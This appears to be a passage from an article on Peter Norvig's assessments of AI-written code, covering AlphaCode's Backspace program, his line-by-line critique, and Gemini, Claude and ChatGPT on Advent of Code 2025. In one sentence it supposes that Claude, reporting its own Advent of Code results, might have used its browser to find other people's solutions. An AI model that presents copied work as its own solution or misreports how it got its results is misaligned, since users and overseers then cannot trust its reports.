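Norvig's two prompts may no longer separate answering directly from writing a program. A reasoning model can do much more computation in response to the list prompt. Many chatbots can also write and run code before replying, and may do so even when the user asks only for a list. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the program executor in methods that run model-written code as part of the reasoning process, and traces the approach from *PAL* to systems that answer questions about images and control robots. Anyone repeating Norvig's test would have to switch off code execution for the list prompt, or at least record when a model used it.

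In December 2025, after a larger programming test, Norvig called the models' performance "a huge improvement over just one year ago", according to Business Process Incubator's *2025 LLMs in Review by Peter Norvig*.

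## Machine-written code beside Norvig's own: AlphaCode in 2022 and Advent of Code in 2025

A program can be correct and still be slow or hard to read or change. Norvig's 2024 tests mainly measured correctness, but he has also read machine-written programs as a colleague would. In 2022 he reviewed one by DeepMind's AlphaCode, and in December 2025 he compared three chatbots' performance on a set of programming puzzles with his own.

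### How AlphaCode wrote programs

AlphaCode attempted problems from programming competitions, where entrants have a few hours to write several programs and a server runs each one on hidden tests. According to Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, it worked like this:

1. DeepMind trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on past competition problems and their solutions.
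2. For each new problem, the model wrote a huge number of programs.
3. The system ran them on the example inputs in the problem statement and discarded those that gave wrong output.
4. It grouped the remaining programs and submitted at most ten.

Ernest Davis, who later joined Marcus in replying to the *Noema* essay, wrote in *A short comment on AlphaCode* that the system generated 50,000 to a million programs per problem. He said the method had "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet", though he granted that DeepMind had trained the monkeys remarkably well. He thought the number of attempts needed would probably grow exponentially with the length of the program, but said that only an experiment could confirm this.

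In simulations of ten recent contests, AlphaCode's average rank was within the top 54.3%. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) describes this as about the level of the median competitor. AlphaCode also solved 34.2% of a separate set of problems newer than its training data.

### The Backspace problem

Li and colleagues illustrate the system with a medium-difficulty problem called Backspace. Someone types a string s letter by letter, but may press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program has to decide whether this can produce a second string, t. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb".

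AlphaCode's program compares the strings s and t, working backward from their last letters. If the letters match, it keeps that letter and moves to the previous one in each string. If they don't, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of the last letter of s. That keypress also deletes an earlier letter, so the program drops two letters from s. The answer is yes if the program matches every letter of t.

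With "ababa" and "bb", the program drops "ba" to leave "aba", drops "ba" again to leave "a", and then drops the "a". Nothing in t has found a match, so the answer is no. A program that only checked whether the letters of t appear in order in s would wrongly output yes.

The program should also always keep a matching letter, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose a solution discards the last letter of s, although it matches, and uses an earlier copy of the same letter. The letters after that copy must all disappear without deleting it, which is possible only if their number is even. The typist could instead keep the last letter and discard the earlier copy along with the letters in between. This discards the same even number of letters, so keeping the match never rules out a solution. Spare letters at the beginning of s don't matter, because Backspace does nothing on an empty screen.

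### Norvig's review of the program

The index of *pytudes* describes Norvig's 2022 notebook as an analysis of AlphaCode's solution to a coding problem. He also went through a program line by line in the slides for a 2023 talk, *Generative AI And Programming* (Norvig, 2023). The slides don't name AlphaCode, but the comments fit its Backspace program down to the variable names:

| In the program | Norvig's comment |
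|---|---|
| All the code runs at the top level | Put it in a function, which is easier to test |
| `t` is first the number of test cases and then the second string | Don't use one name for two things |
| Ten lines read the two strings, turn them into lists and reverse them | Two lines would do |
| The list `c` collects the matched letters | Nothing ever uses `c` |
| The program removes letters from the front of the reversed lists | Don't reverse them, since removing from the end is faster |
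| Five lines deal with a mismatch | Two lines would do |
| Most names are single letters and there are no comments | Explain the code |

None of these comments is an objection to the algorithm. Reusing `t` doesn't cause an error either, because Python fixes the number of repetitions before `t` is reassigned. But a programmer who later used `t` as the number of test cases would get a string instead.

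The comment about speed is more serious. When a program removes the first item of a Python list, Python shifts every remaining item one place. Emptying a list of 100,000 letters this way takes about 5 billion shifts (100,000² ÷ 2), compared with 100,000 removals from the end. Li and colleagues present the program as a correct solution, so it evidently still met the problem's two-second limit. Norvig's own replacement for the five mismatch lines has a similar weakness, since `a = a[2:]` copies the rest of the list each time.

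This version follows his comments and avoids the copying, though the code is not his:

```python
def backspacer(s: str, t: str) -> bool:
    """Can typing s, with Backspace for some letters, produce t?"""
    typed, wanted = list(s), list(t)
    while typed and wanted:
        if typed[-1] == wanted[-1]:
            typed.pop()
            wanted.pop()
        else:
            del typed[-2:]
    return not wanted

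for _ in range(int(input())):
    print("YES" if backspacer(input(), input()) else "NO")
```

It has 12 lines of code, compared with 26 in the listing that the programmer James Shore copied out for *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*.

AlphaCode's method helps explain the faults. The system filtered programs by their output, which doesn't reveal an unused list or a confusing name. The model had also learned from competition entries, which people write in a hurry and rarely need to reread. One of Norvig's slides reads "Half the programmers are below average", probably a reminder that a model trained on public code learns from weak programmers too.

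Tests can also miss wrong answers. Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of competition problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test were incorrect. They added more tests to their own collection and reduced the figure to 4%.

In his slides, Norvig also asks for more than the bare programs AlphaCode submitted. He wanted a conversation like one with a competent colleague, in which the reply would include a function, tests, timings and an informal argument that the function is correct. The user could then compare the function with a simpler but slower version, or a faster but more complicated one.

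### Three chatbots on Advent of Code 2025

The Advent of Code puzzles appear each December. Each puzzle has two parts, and each part has a single answer that the website can check. There were 25 puzzles in 2024 and 12 in 2025.

Norvig solved the 2025 Advent of Code puzzles himself and gave them to Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig about LLMs* records that he announced the outcome on LinkedIn that December. According to Business Process Incubator, he found that the models produced code with the correct answer to every puzzle and were roughly equal in quality. He wrote that they had the knowledge one would want in an experienced software engineer. He was beginning to think he should use an LLM as an assistant for all his coding.

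*The Norvig Partnership* (2026) quotes Norvig as finding the models "maybe 20 times faster" than coding by hand. The page uses his results to promote its publisher's theory of how people and AI work together, so the figure deserves some caution. It refers to the time taken to write a program, not how fast the program runs.

These summaries leave out the model versions, the prompts and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because the website tells users whether an answer is right. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt and can start afresh up to twice, it will solve the puzzle about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). A perfect score on the first attempt would therefore be much more impressive than one after several corrections.

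One of the three models had the same result in another trial that month. The programmer Armin Ronacher gave Claude a web browser, sent it to the Advent of Code website and told it to solve the puzzles on its own. In *Advent of Slop*, a guest post on Ronacher's website, Claude (2025) reports that it completed all 12. Ronacher then asked for programs that would run in under a second in total. The account comes from the model under test, which could have used the browser to find other people's solutions. It still suggests that Norvig's result didn't depend on unusual help from an expert.

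Perfect scores make it impossible to rank the models by correctness. A model that could solve much harder puzzles would get the same 12 out of 12 as one that could barely solve these. Norvig's finding that they were about equal must therefore depend partly on his judgement of their code.

Norvig has a conflict of interest in that judgement, because he is a research director at Google, which makes Gemini. The blogger Philip Greenspun joked in *AI will write such verbose code that only another AI will* that one would expect Gemini to be the clear winner in a Google employee's comparison. A tie is less suspicious than a win, but it could still overrate Gemini if its code was the worst of the three. The conflict doesn't affect which answers were correct, because the website checks them.

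### Was it a huge improvement on 2024?

Norvig wrote that, a year earlier, LLMs could not perform "anywhere near this level". Other people's tests on the 2024 puzzles support this claim, though less strongly when the models had help.

*LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* describes an experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that fully finished 11 of the 25 days. The YouTuber Martin Zikmund ran a similar experiment with ChatGPT Plus. He used o1, an early reasoning model, where he could, but the writer could not see that it made any difference.

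A Google employee who writes as jackpal did better with an experimental Gemini model. jackpal (2024), in *Advent of Code 2024*, describes pasting in the first part of each puzzle, running the Python code that came back, and then doing the same with the second part. When something went wrong, he debugged the program or prompted the model again. These are the results together:

| Test on the 2024 puzzles | Help given | Solved |
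|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not specified | 11 of 25 days |
| ChatGPT Plus | Not specified | 14 of 25 days |
| Experimental Gemini | None | 60% |
| Experimental Gemini | Simple debugging | 75% |
| Experimental Gemini | Strong hints | 90% |

If each of the 12 puzzles in 2025 had been as hard as the average 2024 puzzle, a model with a 60% success rate would have solved them all 0.2% of the time (0.6¹²). A model with a 90% success rate would have done so 28% of the time. The improvement is clear if Norvig gave the models little help, but less clear if he gave them strong hints. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty.

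Twelve successes can't establish near-perfect reliability either, because a model that solves 78% of such puzzles would get all 12 right about one time in 20.

Some of the earlier failures were due to how people ran the tests. In March 2025 jackpal tried a newer model on the same puzzles and reported the results in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Performance on Advent of Code 2024 Puzzles*. The second part of day 24 required the solver to study the particular input that the website supplies. The model never saw that input, so jackpal says this was not a fair test of its ability. The second part of day 21 was a better test because simulating every step would take too long, so the model had to find a cleverer method.

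Prompts can also make it hard to tell how much thinking a model needs. The software company Scott Logic (2024) tested o1-mini with a prompt that asked for JavaScript code without a description of the approach. That would handicap an ordinary LLM more than a reasoning model such as o1-mini, because the ordinary LLM couldn't write out its working first. Scores from tests with different prompts, languages and amounts of help are therefore only roughly comparable.

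### Five times as many lines

Greenspun complained mainly about length. He read Norvig's comparison as showing that AI writes five times as many lines as a person to solve the same problem. He wrote that the models were clever enough to write code that only later models would have the patience to read.

A commenter on his post replied that people who solve Advent of Code usually have a library of helper functions ready, and that Norvig should have counted the lines in his. This could change the ratio a lot. As an invented example, if Norvig's 12 solutions averaged 10 lines and a model's averaged 50, the ratio would be 5. If his solutions also relied on a 120-line library, counting it would add 10 lines to each and lower the ratio to 2.5. The objection is sound for any library that he wrote himself and the models did not have. It is weaker if he has used the library for years, because he then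 has less new code to write and check for each puzzle.

The same commenter argued that "you get what you prompt". He suggested asking the model to write its own library first, then use it in a functional style with few comments. He expected the result to look much like Norvig's code. His suggested prompt also told the model to use tricks suited to the specific input rather than aim for generality. A user who doesn't specify any of this is likely to get code that is more cautious and general, and so longer.

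Extra lines aren't always a fault. In his 2023 slides, Norvig asked for explanations and tests, which make a program longer but easier to trust. But he also showed that ten of AlphaCode's lines could be replaced with two that did the same job. To compare lengths fairly, one would leave out comments and tests, include any helper functions, and then check whether the remaining code does more than the shorter version.

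Another reader of Greenspun's post wanted AI to be able to write "negative code", a change that makes a program shorter and also clearer or faster. Advent of Code doesn't test this because every puzzle starts from an empty file. In a program that a company maintains for years, unnecessary code accumulates, a problem that one-off puzzles can't reveal. Another commenter gave one anecdote of this from a large company, where programmers patched faulty AI-written code with more code until projects became hard to manage.

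### From puzzles to working software

Shore argued in his article on AlphaCode that algorithms are a very small part of programming. Programmers spend most of their effort finding out what people want and expressing it clearly, in a form that is easy to change. In Advent of Code, they don't have to find out what people want, since each puzzle states exactly what to compute and comes with examples. They also have little reason to make the program clear and easy to change, because hardly anyone needs to change it afterwards.

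The way companies train models may widen the gap between puzzles and other work. The programmer Simon Willison says that coding agents, programs in which an LLM writes and runs code over many steps, became good in November 2025, a month before Norvig's comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of that year on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks that a computer can check and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Advent of Code consists of such tasks, so it should show the benefit especially clearly, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a colleague will understand the code next year.

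Models may therefore master self-contained puzzles well before they can satisfy the maintainers of large projects. Norvig's comparison can't show whether this is true, because Advent of Code has no large projects.

Someone who used an LLM for all their coding, as Norvig was inclined to do, would still need to review the programs. Leaving the review to the model that wrote them may be unwise, because a model that misinterpreted the task could make the same mistake when checking its work.

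The three models Norvig tested all solved every puzzle, but the puzzles had checkable answers, and the models could still differ considerably on the larger projects that someone like Norvig would give an assistant.
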